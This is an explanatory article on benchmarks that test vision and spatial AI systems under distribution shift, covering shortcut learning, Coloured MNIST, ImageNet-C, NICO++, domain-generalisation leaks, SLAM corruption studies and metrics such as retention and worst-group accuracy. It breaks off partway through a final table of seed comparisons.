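# Out-of-distribution generalisation benchmarks for AI systems in visual and spatial tasks

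## What does it mean to test a vision system outside its training distribution?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on data that differ systematically from its training data. A benchmark for this ability consists of a scoring rule and a fixed set of images, videos or simulated scenes whose colours, rotations, lighting, surroundings or other conditions differ from those in the training data. Researchers build such benchmarks because the conditions in which a vision system is used rarely match exactly those in which its developers collected the training images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to identify the hospital,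 for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

### The ordinary test

Developers usually gather one pool of labelled images, shuffle it, train on one part and test on the rest. Both parts then have the same range and mix of conditions, and statisticians call the test images independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training images. A model that has only memorised its training images fails this test, but a model that has learned a wrong rule still passes if the rule works throughout the pool.

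Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the problem with drawings of stars and moons. In their training images, every star sits at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two classes: shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and position. The i.i.d. test images repeat this arrangement, so a good score on them does not reveal which rule a network has learned. A small, fully connected network scored very well on them but dropped to random guessing when position no longer matched category, because it had learned position. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on i.i.d. data but fails elsewhere. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over an image.

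Shuffling data before splitting it into training and test sets discards evidence. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly across training and test images. This made the two sets more similar but discarded any information about which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

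Two models with equal i.i.d. scores may perform differently once conditions change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports such differences under stress tests between models that differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed used in training. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for deliberately producing sets of such models. It concludes that validation on in-distribution data is not a reliable way to choose a model for other conditions, contrary to suggestions elsewhere that in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores are correlated. It also cautions that a high out-of-distribution score can occur by accident.

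### Distribution shift and its kinds

Let x be an image and y the correct answer for it. The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives how often each image and answer occur together, and the test data follow a joint distribution Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). The term covers both shifts to conditions that were absent or rare in the training data, which are out-of-distribution in the strict sense, and shifts that change only the proportions of familiar conditions. Even the developers of models trained on images from across the web may be unsure what P contains.

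A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y), and the standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. A model trained on daytime street photographs receives night-time ones, in which a bicycle is still a bicycle.
- **Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Deer make up nine tenths of the training pictures from a wildlife camera and half of the test pictures, though each species looks as it did before.
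- **Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x). A factory tightens its standard, and a photograph of a scratched panel that used to count as "acceptable" now counts as "defective".

Under covariate shift, the images change but the correct answer for any given image does not. Even then, Arjovsky and colleagues observe that if the new images do not overlap with the old ones at all, there is no reason, without prior knowledge, to expect a model to perform well on them. Every out-of-distribution test therefore depends on an assumption about what stays constant.

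### Range, combination and correlation

Nobody can write down P(x), the probability distribution, for photographs, so researchers describe scenes by factors of variation, which are properties such as colour, size or camera angle that a benchmark changes on purpose. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) assume that only the mix of factors changes between training and testing, while the process that turns factors into pixels stays fixed. Their running example is dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes to which they add colour.

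A model may have to handle a value v of some factor that never appeared in training, such as red when no training shape was red. In symbols, P(v) = 0 and Q(v) > 0, where P is the training distribution and Q is the test distribution. Wiles and colleagues require the training data to contain at least two values of the factor, because a model trained on only one colour has had no chance to learn that colour can vary. They treat an unseen value as the extreme case of what they call low-data drift, in which the value occurs in training but far less often than in the test.

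A test can also combine familiar values of attributes such as size and shape in new ways. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, give the example of a training set of small hearts and large squares and a test set of small squares and large hearts. In their extrapolation test, by contrast, the training set contains small and medium-sized objects and the test set contains large ones.

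In 2021, Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 learning methods, to identify the factors of each image, such as an object's shape and size. Most failed on new combinations of factors and on values beyond the trained range, and none succeeded on all the tests. When a value was beyond the trained range, the models tended to give an answer closer to the training average, such as "medium" for a very large heart. They usually still got the other, familiar factors of the same image right. New combinations caused much less trouble on Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects in a room, perhaps because the floor, wall and object are in nearly the same place in every picture.

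Pretraining has since improved accuracy under distribution shift considerably. Jeon, Choi and colleagues trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, on five datasets with controlled shifts (*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, 2025). Its average accuracy across the shifts was 62.4% when trained from scratch and 81.5% when first pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

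Finally, the system must cope when a spurious correlation breaks, meaning that a feature linked to the right answer in training is no longer linked to it elsewhere. In the usual example, a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels on pictures where most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. It learns to sort green landscapes from beige ones, so it fails on a cow on a beach. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) models an image as X = f(Y, Z, ε), where Y is the answer, Z is a nuisance factor such as background or style, and ε is random noise. The image always depends on Z, but this becomes a problem when Z is also correlated with Y in the training data. For example, if aerial photographers record cities in summer and countryside in winter, a classifier can tell them apart by the light.

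The last two demands, new combinations and broken correlations, can overlap. If all training hearts are small and all training squares are large, size predicts shape perfectly, so asking a model for the shape of a large heart tests both. Researchers who study spurious correlations often leave a few counterexamples in the training set (1% in the tests by Jeon and colleagues) so that the data contain some evidence against the shortcut.

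Spurious correlation appears to be the hardest of these conditions. Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using more than 100,000 models in all. Accuracy was lowest under spurious correlation, followed by unseen attribute values and then rare ones. Combining two shifts generally lowered accuracy further, but adding a second shift to a spurious correlation made little difference. These results depend on the attributes and shift strengths the experimenters chose, so they are better evidence of a tendency than of a fixed order.

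### A worked example: Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST to isolate a spurious correlation in a form simple enough to calculate by hand. The task is to sort digits into two classes. Each image first gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. The experimenters then flip that label with probability 25% to get the final label, which counts as correct. They colour the image red for final label 1 and green for final label 0, then flip the colour with a probability that depends on which training or test set the image belongs to. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reuses the dataset with the same probabilities and reports 30,000 images in each of two training sets and 10,000 in the test set.

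| | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of flipping the colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Colour agrees with the final label | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit agrees with the final label | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training favours colour because it minimises the average error over all training images pooled together. Across the two training sets, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average, and the digit 75%. Colour is right and the digit wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of all training images, while the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%, so following colour produces fewer errors when the cues conflict. In the test set the corresponding shares are 2.5% and 67.5%, so following colour is wrong in nearly every conflict. A model that uses only colour should score 85% in training and 10% in the test, where guessing would score 50%.

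The published figures are close to this, but both are a little higher. The ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. No general rule can exceed 85% on the training sets, because the label flips are random, so the extra 2.4 points must come from fitting the flips of individual training images. The test score is above 10%, which implies that the network sometimes followed the digit when it conflicted with the colour. If it did so equally often whichever cue was right, following the digit in about one in nine conflicts would account for the difference.

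As a control, Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on greyscale versions of the images. It scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, near the 75% ceiling that the label noise sets for any rule based on the digit. The greyscale network scored 14 points lower in training than the network trained on colour images but did far better under the shift, so an i.i.d. test would have favoured the wrong network.

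Colour can be identified as the unreliable cue because it agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while the digit's agreement stays at 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which uses such differences by penalising a model when the best final classification step differs between training sets. Their IRM network reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. Coloured MNIST is still in use, but later tests of IRM, the method it was meant to support, have been unfavourable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reran Coloured MNIST with variations and reported failures, most clearly in versions where colour was the stable cue and the digit the unstable one. In the 2025 comparison by Jeon and colleagues, IRM averaged 59.8% on the controlled datasets against 62.4% for plain ResNet18, and 39.5% against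 53.9% on three real-world datasets, with all models trained from scratch.

In the terms defined above, P(y|x) changes. Given roughly equal numbers of each label, a red 3 has final label 1 about 65% of the time in the pooled training sets and about 4% of the time in the test set. Yet nobody has altered the labelling rule, as the factory did with its scratched panels; only the link between colour and label has moved. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give this case its own name, correlation shift, and oppose it to diversity shift, in which features occur in one set and are absent from the other. With p and q for the training and test distributions and z for a feature that does not determine the label, they measure the two as follows:

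- diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one of the sets;
- correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features found in both, with the sum running over the labels y.

Both measures run from 0 to 1. In Coloured MNIST, the recipe gives colour a diversity shift of 0, since red and green occur in both sets, and a correlation shift of 0.75. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction, treating diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. The distinction also helps describe shifts that people can barely see. Networks score worse on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet, even though its photographs look much like the originals, and Ye and colleagues estimate a non-trivial correlation shift between the two.

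### Neighbouring problems, and four tasks

Out-of-distribution generalisation means getting the answer right on an unfamiliar input. It differs from out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising that an input is unfamiliar so that the system can abstain or call for help. The tests described here also differ from adversarial attacks, which search for a change to the input, often one too small for a person to see, that makes a particular model fail. These tests change the conditions without targeting any one model's weaknesses.

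The same definitions apply to tasks beyond still images, with different x and y. In recognition, x is an image and y is the name or properties of what it shows. In object tracking, x is a video with one object marked at the start, and y is that object's position in every later frame. The object may change colour or turn around during the video, so conditions can shift within a single test. In prediction, x is the scene so far, often with an action, and y is what happens next. Models that do this are called world models, and a planner can use them to compare actions before taking one. In robot control, x is the camera view, usually with an instruction, and y is a movement.

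In control, unlike the other three tasks, each movement changes the next image. A robot that misjudges a cup under a new lamp may knock it over and then have to act in a scene that neither its training data nor the test's designers had included. Control is therefore scored by the share of attempts completed, whereas recognition is scored by the share of correct labels, so a ten-point drop does not mean the same thing in both.

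## How is a benchmark for changed conditions built?

Researchers produce distribution shifts by editing existing images, rendering artificial scenes, or collecting new photographs. Editing and rendering let them choose exactly what changes. New photographs are more realistic, but several conditions usually change at once.

### Editing existing images

ImageNet-C is a widely used benchmark of edited images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 types of corruption to them, each at five levels of severity. This gives 75 corrupted versions of the set. The types fall into four groups:

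- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

A corrupted copy of a photograph keeps the same object, pose and correct label, so if a model names the clean photograph correctly and a blurred copy wrongly, the blur caused the error. The control is slightly imperfect because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. They discourage training on the corruptions in the test, since the benchmark is meant to measure how models cope with new ones. To put easy and hard corruptions on one scale, they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network.

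It is less certain that the edits resemble real conditions. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random pattern laid over the picture without regard to distance, whereas real fog hides a distant hill more than a nearby car. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, therefore built a set of 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of the scene. For fog, they calculate the new colour I of each pixel x as

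I(x) = R(x) t(x) + A (1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β d(x)).

Here R is the clean image, A is the light the fog adds, d is the distance from the camera and β is the density of the fog. If β is 0.05 per metre, the foggy image retains 61% of the light from a car 10 metres away and 8% of the light from a wall 50 metres away.

To create motion blur, the program turns the image into a 3D cloud of coloured points, moves a virtual camera through it and renders the view at each step. It then fills in surfaces that were hidden in the original and combines the views, so nearby objects blur more than distant ones. New light sources, camera angles and obstructions require a full 3D model of the scene's surfaces. Three of the 20 corruptions use no 3D information: low-light noise, the sensor noise of a high ISO setting, and a reduced number of colours.

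Ordinary photographs have no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used a network to estimate depth when they applied some of their corruptions to ImageNet. They judged the results realistic, but any error in the estimate still puts blur or fog in the wrong place.

### Rendering scenes with settable factors

A renderer can turn an object around to show its back and leave everything else unchanged, which is hard to do by editing a photograph. *PUG* (2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, is a family of rendered scenes. Its developers import 3D objects and backgrounds into Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, and build a simple scene with adjustable settings. They package the scene as a program, and other researchers can request images from it with a short Python script and a settings file.

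Rendered images may differ from photographs in unintended ways, and Kar and colleagues warn that results from simulators may not generalise. For a model trained on photographs, a rendered test introduces at least two changes: the artificial look of the scene and the factor under study. Benchmark builders can partly separate their effects by comparing each shifted scene with a default scene from the same renderer.

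Benchmark designers must also decide which combinations of settings to test. Suppose a scene has four factors (object colour, table texture, light direction and camera angle), each with a default value and two shifted values. Changing one factor at a time gives 4 × 2 = 8 shifted conditions. Testing every combination gives 3⁴ = 81 conditions: the default scene, 8 with one factor changed, 24 with two, 32 with three and 16 with all four.

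Imagine that a model scores 90% on the default scene, 80% under a new light and 85% with a new table. Since nothing else changed, the light cost 10 points and the table 5. If these losses simply add up, the model will score 75% when both change. If it scores 50% instead, the two factors interact:

interaction = score with both − score with new light − score with new table + default score = 50 − 80 − 85 + 90 = −25 points.

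The 24 two-factor conditions can reveal this loss from interacting factors, which the 8 single-factor conditions cannot. Jeon and colleagues found such interactions when they added a second shift to a spurious correlation. A benchmark that always changes all four factors together measures the total loss but cannot attribute it to any of them.

With 200 images per condition, the default and the 8 single-factor conditions need 1,800 images, and the 81 combinations need 16,200. The difference matters little for rendered images but a lot when each test is an attempt by a physical robot. Spreading 1,800 images evenly over all 81 combinations leaves about 22 for each, which is too few to judge any one combination. But each value of each factor appears in 600 images, so the estimate of a factor's average effect is more precise than it would be with 200. This effect is averaged over many settings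 of the other factors, so it may differ from the effect in the default scene.

In both layouts, a factor includes everything that its setting changes. Moving a lamp also moves the shadows and changes how bright the table looks, so a drop in performance attributed to "light direction" includes these effects.

Benchmark builders can also change the training set and keep the test set fixed. The version of dSprites used by Jeon and colleagues has three shapes, three object colours, three background colours and three sizes, which make 81 combinations. The model has to identify the shape, so the other three factors can be shifted. The test set contains equal numbers of every combination. For training, the researchers remove a colour, make it rare or tie it to one shape. Because every model is tested on the same images, harder test images cannot explain a lower score. However, each condition requires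 training a new model. Jeon and colleagues also tested ready-made models such as GPT-4o, and each had the same score in every condition of a dataset because its own training had not changed.

### Collecting new photographs

Photographs avoid the doubts about artificial images, but taking them specially, as was done for ObjectNet, requires a lot of manual work. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) searched the web for them instead. It uses 80 categories, such as dog and bicycle, and ten contexts that apply to all of them: grass, water, sand, rock, autumn, winter, indoor, outdoor, dim and dark. Each category also has ten contexts of its own, which include actions, colours and camera angles.

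The team entered more than 32,000 search phrases, such as "dog sitting on grass", and downloaded over a million images. Two people labelled the category and context of each image, and the team kept only the images on which both agreed, about 232,400 in total.

The labels record where the dog is, but nothing else about the photographs is held constant. A dog in water may be wet, half hidden and farther from the camera than a dog on grass, so a lower score on the water photographs cannot be attributed to the background alone.

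Zhang and colleagues controlled for the difficulty of each context by also training a network on other photographs from that context. Ordinary training without any water photographs gave 71.0% accuracy on water, compared with 86.2% for the control. For dim photographs, the figures were 72.4% and 89.3%. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered accuracy slightly more on dim photographs (16.9 points) than on water photographs (15.2 points). The raw score was lower on water because those photographs were harder even for a network that had trained on similar ones.

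The benchmark also depends on labels meaning the same thing in every context. Zhang and colleagues estimated how often the labelling rule of one group of images contradicts that of another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimate was 0.19 for NICO++ and between 0.45 and 0.61 for five older datasets. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they estimated each rule by training a model on one group. A model that generalises badly would produce the same disagreement even if the labels meant the same thing everywhere.

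### Leave-one-domain-out testing and its leaks

Many collections divide their images into domains, which are groups that share a source, style or context. PACS, for example, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. In leave-one-domain-out testing, researchers train a model on three of these domains and test it on the fourth. They repeat this with each domain as the test domain, then average the four scores.

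Zhang and colleagues call this a compromise that researchers make because their datasets have few domains. It uses a different model for each test domain, whereas a single deployed model may have to handle many new conditions. For NICO++, they train on four contexts and test on two others, and do this three times to cover the six contexts that were public at the time.

Information about the test domain can still leak into the model. Developers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, and if they pick those that score best on the test domain, the published score will be too high. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a training method is incomplete without a rule for making this choice. It introduced DomainBed, a common test framework with seven datasets, nine baseline methods and three selection rules. Ordinary training, run carefully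 in this framework, matched the best specialised methods of the time. At least one later method, SWAD (2021), has done better. It favours solutions that still work when the network's weights change slightly, and it came first in every ranking in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Yu and colleagues also measured how much choosing settings with the test domain, rather than with held-out images from the training domains, can inflate a score. It raised average accuracy by 1.26 points on three NICO++ contexts (grass, outdoor and water) and by 0.49 points on three others (autumn, rock and dim). The gains fell to 0.72 and 0.10 points when the same settings had to serve all three contexts in a group.

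These amounts are small, but so are the differences between methods. In the NICO++ comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the best of 19 specialised methods beat ordinary training by only 1.9 points. DomainBed's standard procedure removes the most direct leak by selecting settings on images from the training domains, but researchers can still use what they know about test results to narrow the range of settings beforehand.

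Pretraining can cause a second leak. Most of these experiments start from a network already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and some test domains closely resemble ImageNet. Yu and colleagues looked for this leak by comparing fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network on the training domains, with linear probing, which adjusts only the last layer and so relies more on what the network learned in pretraining. On PACS, linear probing scored 97.7% on photographs and fine-tuning 97.4%. On sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, linear probing scored 45.9% and fine-tuning 77.1%. The training domains therefore contributed a great deal to recognising sketches but little to recognising photographs.

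OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, shows a similar effect. After pretraining with labels, linear probing averaged 67.9% and fine-tuning 65.5%. After pretraining on images alone, with a method called MoCo-v2, fine-tuning did better, averaging 57.3% against 43.4% for linear probing. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods using either pretraining without labels or no pretraining. The change altered their ranking of ten methods considerably. Fishr fell from third place to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second.

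A leak is one possible reason why linear probing does well. Another is that fine-tuning damages features that were already good, as in theoretical work that Yu and colleagues cite. The link with similarity to ImageNet supports the leak explanation. However, label-free pretraining on ImageNet still exposes the network to its photographs, so it only reduces the overlap. Their advice is meant for measuring what a method learns from the training domains. Someone who only wants the most accurate system should use the strongest pretraining available.

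### Why one degree of shift is not enough

A model that withstands mild noise may fail when the noise becomes slightly stronger. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) describes tests on handwritten digits with ten increasing levels of noise. The researchers trained networks on clean and mildly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 specialised methods. They picked the best models at one noise level and tested them at the others. In one case, the models' average accuracy fell by more than 10% when the noise was only slightly stronger. Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it.

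The researchers suggest that the model trained in the ordinary way relied on small local details of the digits, which predict the answer well until noise destroys them. Testing at only one noise level, on either side of that point, would be misleading. Averaging over levels can also mislead. A model that scores 90, 85, 60, 30 and 10% at five severities averages 55%, as does one that scores 70, 65, 55, 45 and 40%, but the two suit very different uses.

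Success under a strong shift does not guarantee success under a mild one. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled the noise levels in between. But networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits did not always do well at small angles, and sometimes did worse there than networks trained on upright digits alone. In a set of small photographs with simulated low light, adding very dark images to the training set lowered accuracy even on clean images.

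Pretraining did not remove this sensitivity. The researchers trained a new last layer on clean digits for CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP then matched networks trained from scratch on clean digits but lost accuracy much faster as noise increased. On rotated digits, it did slightly worse than those networks at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training images rarely contained this kind of noise.

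Severity numbers are also hard to compare between benchmarks. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) shows that two software tools offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, but level 3 in one does not match level 3 in the other. Even within one tool, the steps between levels are uneven. Becker and colleagues keep the existing levels and report how much each one changes an image from its clean original, using PSNR for pixel differences, SSIM for structural changes, and LPIPS for differences estimated by a network trained on perceptual similarity. Kar and colleagues had already used SSIM to match the severities of their corruptions to those of ImageNet-C.

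The taxonomy also classifies each degradation by its visible effect and by its source, which may be the surroundings, the lens and sensor, image processing, or transmission. Blur from a badly focused lens varies with distance from the camera, while blur from a camera's smoothing software often covers the whole image evenly. A detector that works on images with one kind of blur may fail on images with the other. Two images that differ from the clean image by the same amount may not be equally hard for a model, and Becker and colleagues offer their measurements only as descriptions of the images.

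### Do cheap corruptions pick the right system?

An August 2026 study compared simple and depth-based corruptions on a practical choice between systems. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a program works out a camera's own path from its video. Robots and self-driving cars use it to know where they are. The three systems were:

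- ORB-SLAM2, which follows distinctive points chosen by hand-written rules and corrects its path when it recognises a place;
- DPVO, which follows a sparse set of learned image patches and optimises only over recent frames;
- DROID-SLAM, which matches images densely with a learned network and optimises over the whole path.

The researchers used the released models without further training. They made 115 corrupted copies of one drive from KITTI, a collection of videos recorded from a car, by applying 23 effects at five severities each. Thirteen of the effects were simple image edits, such as blur and contrast. Seven were effects that the researchers call geometry-aware, namely near and far focus, flash, fog, rain, low light and ISO noise. The other three were compound effects, which added a contrast change to brightness, fog or rain.

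They first recorded whether a system returned a usable path. For usable paths, they aligned the estimate with the true path and calculated the typical distance between the two (the root mean square error). Some runs were missing from the archive, so the comparison of DPVO with DROID-SLAM covers only settings with results for both.

| Type of corruption | ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path | DPVO had a lower error than DROID-SLAM |
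|---|---|---|
| Simple image edits | 37 of 63 runs | 30 of 43 settings |
| Geometry-aware | 15 of 23 runs | 0 of 33 settings |
| Compound | 10 of 15 runs | 1 of 15 settings |

ORB-SLAM2 often failed, and it never returned a usable path under Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow. DPVO and DROID-SLAM always returned a path, but it was frequently more than 100 metres off under geometry-aware and compound corruptions. A wrong path can be more dangerous for a vehicle than no path, because lost tracking can trigger a backup sensor while a wrong position may go unnoticed. None of the systems was reliably accurate on clean video either. Over 11 clean drives, ORB-SLAM2 had a median error of 8.2 metres, but its error reached 518 metres on one drive. The median errors for DPVO and DROID-SLAM were 64.9 and 82.0 metres.

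An engineer using only the simple edits would have chosen DPVO, but DROID-SLAM did better under every geometry-aware effect. Thomas and colleagues then tested both systems on 4Seasons, a set of real drives in different weather and light. On a rainy drive, DROID-SLAM's error was 16.4 metres lower than DPVO's, close to the 18.0-metre difference under synthetic rain with contrast. On a winter drive, it was 5.2 metres lower, compared with 2.3 under synthetic fog with contrast. On an evening drive, DPVO's error was 10.9 metres lower, although DROID-SLAM's had been 5.5 metres lower under synthetic brightness with contrast.

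Agreement in two of three conditions is weak evidence that the synthetic tests predict real results. Picking one of the two systems at random for each drive would identify the better one in at least two of three drives half the time. All three synthetic averages favoured DROID-SLAM, so always choosing DROID-SLAM would have done equally well. The real drives also used different routes and cameras from the synthetic ones.

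The study does not establish that scene geometry caused the reversal, because the simple edits and the geometry-aware effects contain different conditions. Fog, for instance, appears only in the geometry-aware group, so it cannot be compared with uniform fog. That group also includes low light and ISO noise, where DROID-SLAM won too, although the corresponding noise effects in 3D Common Corruptions use no depth. The type of degradation may therefore matter as much as the geometry. All 115 copies come from a single route, with one run per condition, so the 33 wins are not independent results. The researchers also did not remove or swap parts of the two systems, so DROID-SLAM's advantage could come from its dense matching, its optimisation over the whole path or something else.

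Under synthetic rain, DROID-SLAM's error unexpectedly fell from 111.9 metres at the mildest severity level to 87.9 metres at the strongest, so a higher severity setting did not always make the test harder.

Despite these limits, the reversal is a reason not to choose a system for rain or fog based only on its scores on simple edits. Thomas and colleagues recommend simple edits for broad, inexpensive screening, geometry-aware corruptions for studying particular effects, and recordings made in actual bad conditions for checking the conclusions.

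## How is transfer to new conditions measured?

Benchmarks for transfer give each model at least two scores, one under familiar conditions and one under changed conditions. Researchers summarise these scores in several ways, and the method they choose can affect which model appears to transfer better.

### Four basic measures

Let S₀ be a model's score without the shift and S₁ its score with it. Both may be accuracies or success rates.

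| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| OOD score | S₁ | How well does the model work under the new conditions? |
| Drop in points | S₀ − S₁ | How much performance does the change cost? |
| Retention | S₁ / S₀ | What share of its performance does the model keep? |
| Worst-group accuracy | the lowest S_g over all groups g | How well does the model do on the group it handles worst? |

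Someone choosing a system for use under the new conditions needs the OOD score. The drop and retention describe the effect of the change, and both can make a poor system look good. A model that falls from 90% to 72% loses 18 points, while one that falls from 50% to 40% loses only 10. Both have a retention of 0.80, but the first is correct far more often under the new conditions.

Worst-group accuracy exposes failures that an average hides. If a classifier gets 97% of common cases right but only 40% of a group that makes up 5% of the test, its average is still 94%. *ODP-Bench*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, uses the worst group as the whole test set for three datasets. One is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women, so the worst group is blond men.

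Worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small. One CelebA group has 180 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Picking the lowest score after the test also biases the result downward. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten groups of 50 images, its lowest observed score will average about 71%. Yu and colleagues avoid this bias by using earlier studies to choose the group in advance.

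### Corruption error relative to a reference network

Scores on ImageNet-C are relative to the errors of AlexNet. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and R(s, c) the error rate of AlexNet. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ R(s, c),

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. An mCE of 100% matches AlexNet, and lower is better.

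This measure rewards a model for being accurate on clean images as well as for resisting corruption. The relative form removes the clean errors first:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [R(s, c) − R(clean)].

Suppose a reference network misclassifies 40% of clean images and 80% of blurred ones, while a newer network misclassifies 20% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, so it makes fewer errors on blurred images. Its relative corruption error is 40/40, or 100%, because blur adds 40 percentage points of error to both networks. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. Mean corruption error (mCE) fell substantially from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but relative mCE hardly changed.

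### A comparison in which the measures disagree

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which a planner must push a T-shaped block into a target position. The models included LeWM, which learns its own encoder from the task's images, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder pretrained on other images. One test changed the block's colour.

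| | Original colour | New colour | Drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 50.8% | 22.0% | 28.8 points | 0.43 |
| DINO-WM | 20.0% | 18.0% | 2.0 points | 0.90 |

LeWM has the higher success rate in both conditions, but DINO-WM has the smaller drop and the higher retention. These two measures do not show that DINO-WM handles new colours well. It failed four fifths of the attempts before the colour changed, so its success rate could not fall much further. A planner that moved at random would have a retention close to 1, because the colour of the block would not affect it.

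Some successes may also happen by chance. In *VIScore*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) ran a random policy on a version of Push-T with other block shapes, and it succeeded in 10.1% of attempts with nearby goals. Retention above chance is (S₁ − c) / (S₀ − c), where S₀ and S₁ are the model's success rates in the original and new conditions and c is the success rate of a random policy. The same correction matters for recognition. A two-class model that falls from 60% to 55% accuracy has a plain retention of 0.92, but it has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

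The starting score also depends on which condition counts as unchanged. In the table above, the starting condition keeps the block's original colour but takes start and goal positions from random movements, whereas the models were trained on expert demonstrations. On expert data, LeWM succeeded in 94% of attempts and DINO-WM in 92%. Relative to those scores, retention under the new colour is 0.23 for LeWM and 0.20 for DINO-WM. This reverses their order because both models had already lost much of their performance before the colour changed, and DINO-WM had lost more.

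### Uncertainty from episodes and seeds

A success rate from n independent attempts has an approximate 95% confidence interval of

S ± 1.96 √(S(1 − S)/n).

The appendix to the paper by Maes and colleagues gives 50 attempts for the comparison on expert data and 256 for an analysis of prediction errors, but no number for the colour test. The scores suggest that both numbers apply. LeWM's 50.8% matches 130 successes in 256, and the other three scores match whole numbers of successes in 50. On that assumption, the intervals are:

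- LeWM, original colour: 45% to 57%
- LeWM, new colour: 11% to 33%
- DINO-WM, original colour: 9% to 31%
- DINO-WM, new colour: 7% to 29%

LeWM's drop is too large to be due to chance. DINO-WM had only one fewer success, 9 instead of 10, and its retention could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2. The test also has too few attempts to show which model is better under the new colour. If the true success rates were 22% and 18%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require roughly 1,600 attempts per model.

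The problem is worse when every research group uses the same test episodes. In these planning tests, an evaluation seed is a number that determines which starts and goals the program draws. Wu and colleagues compared LeWM with VIS-WM, a version with a different training term for keeping the encoder from giving every image the same output. They used the usual single seed, with 50 episodes, and then three new seeds.

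| Task | Customary seed: LeWM | Customary seed: VIS-WM | Fresh seeds: LeWM | Fresh seeds: VIS-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 96% | 98% | 91% | 92% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 86% | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Two-Room (moving between rooms) | 87% | 97% | 90% | 92% |

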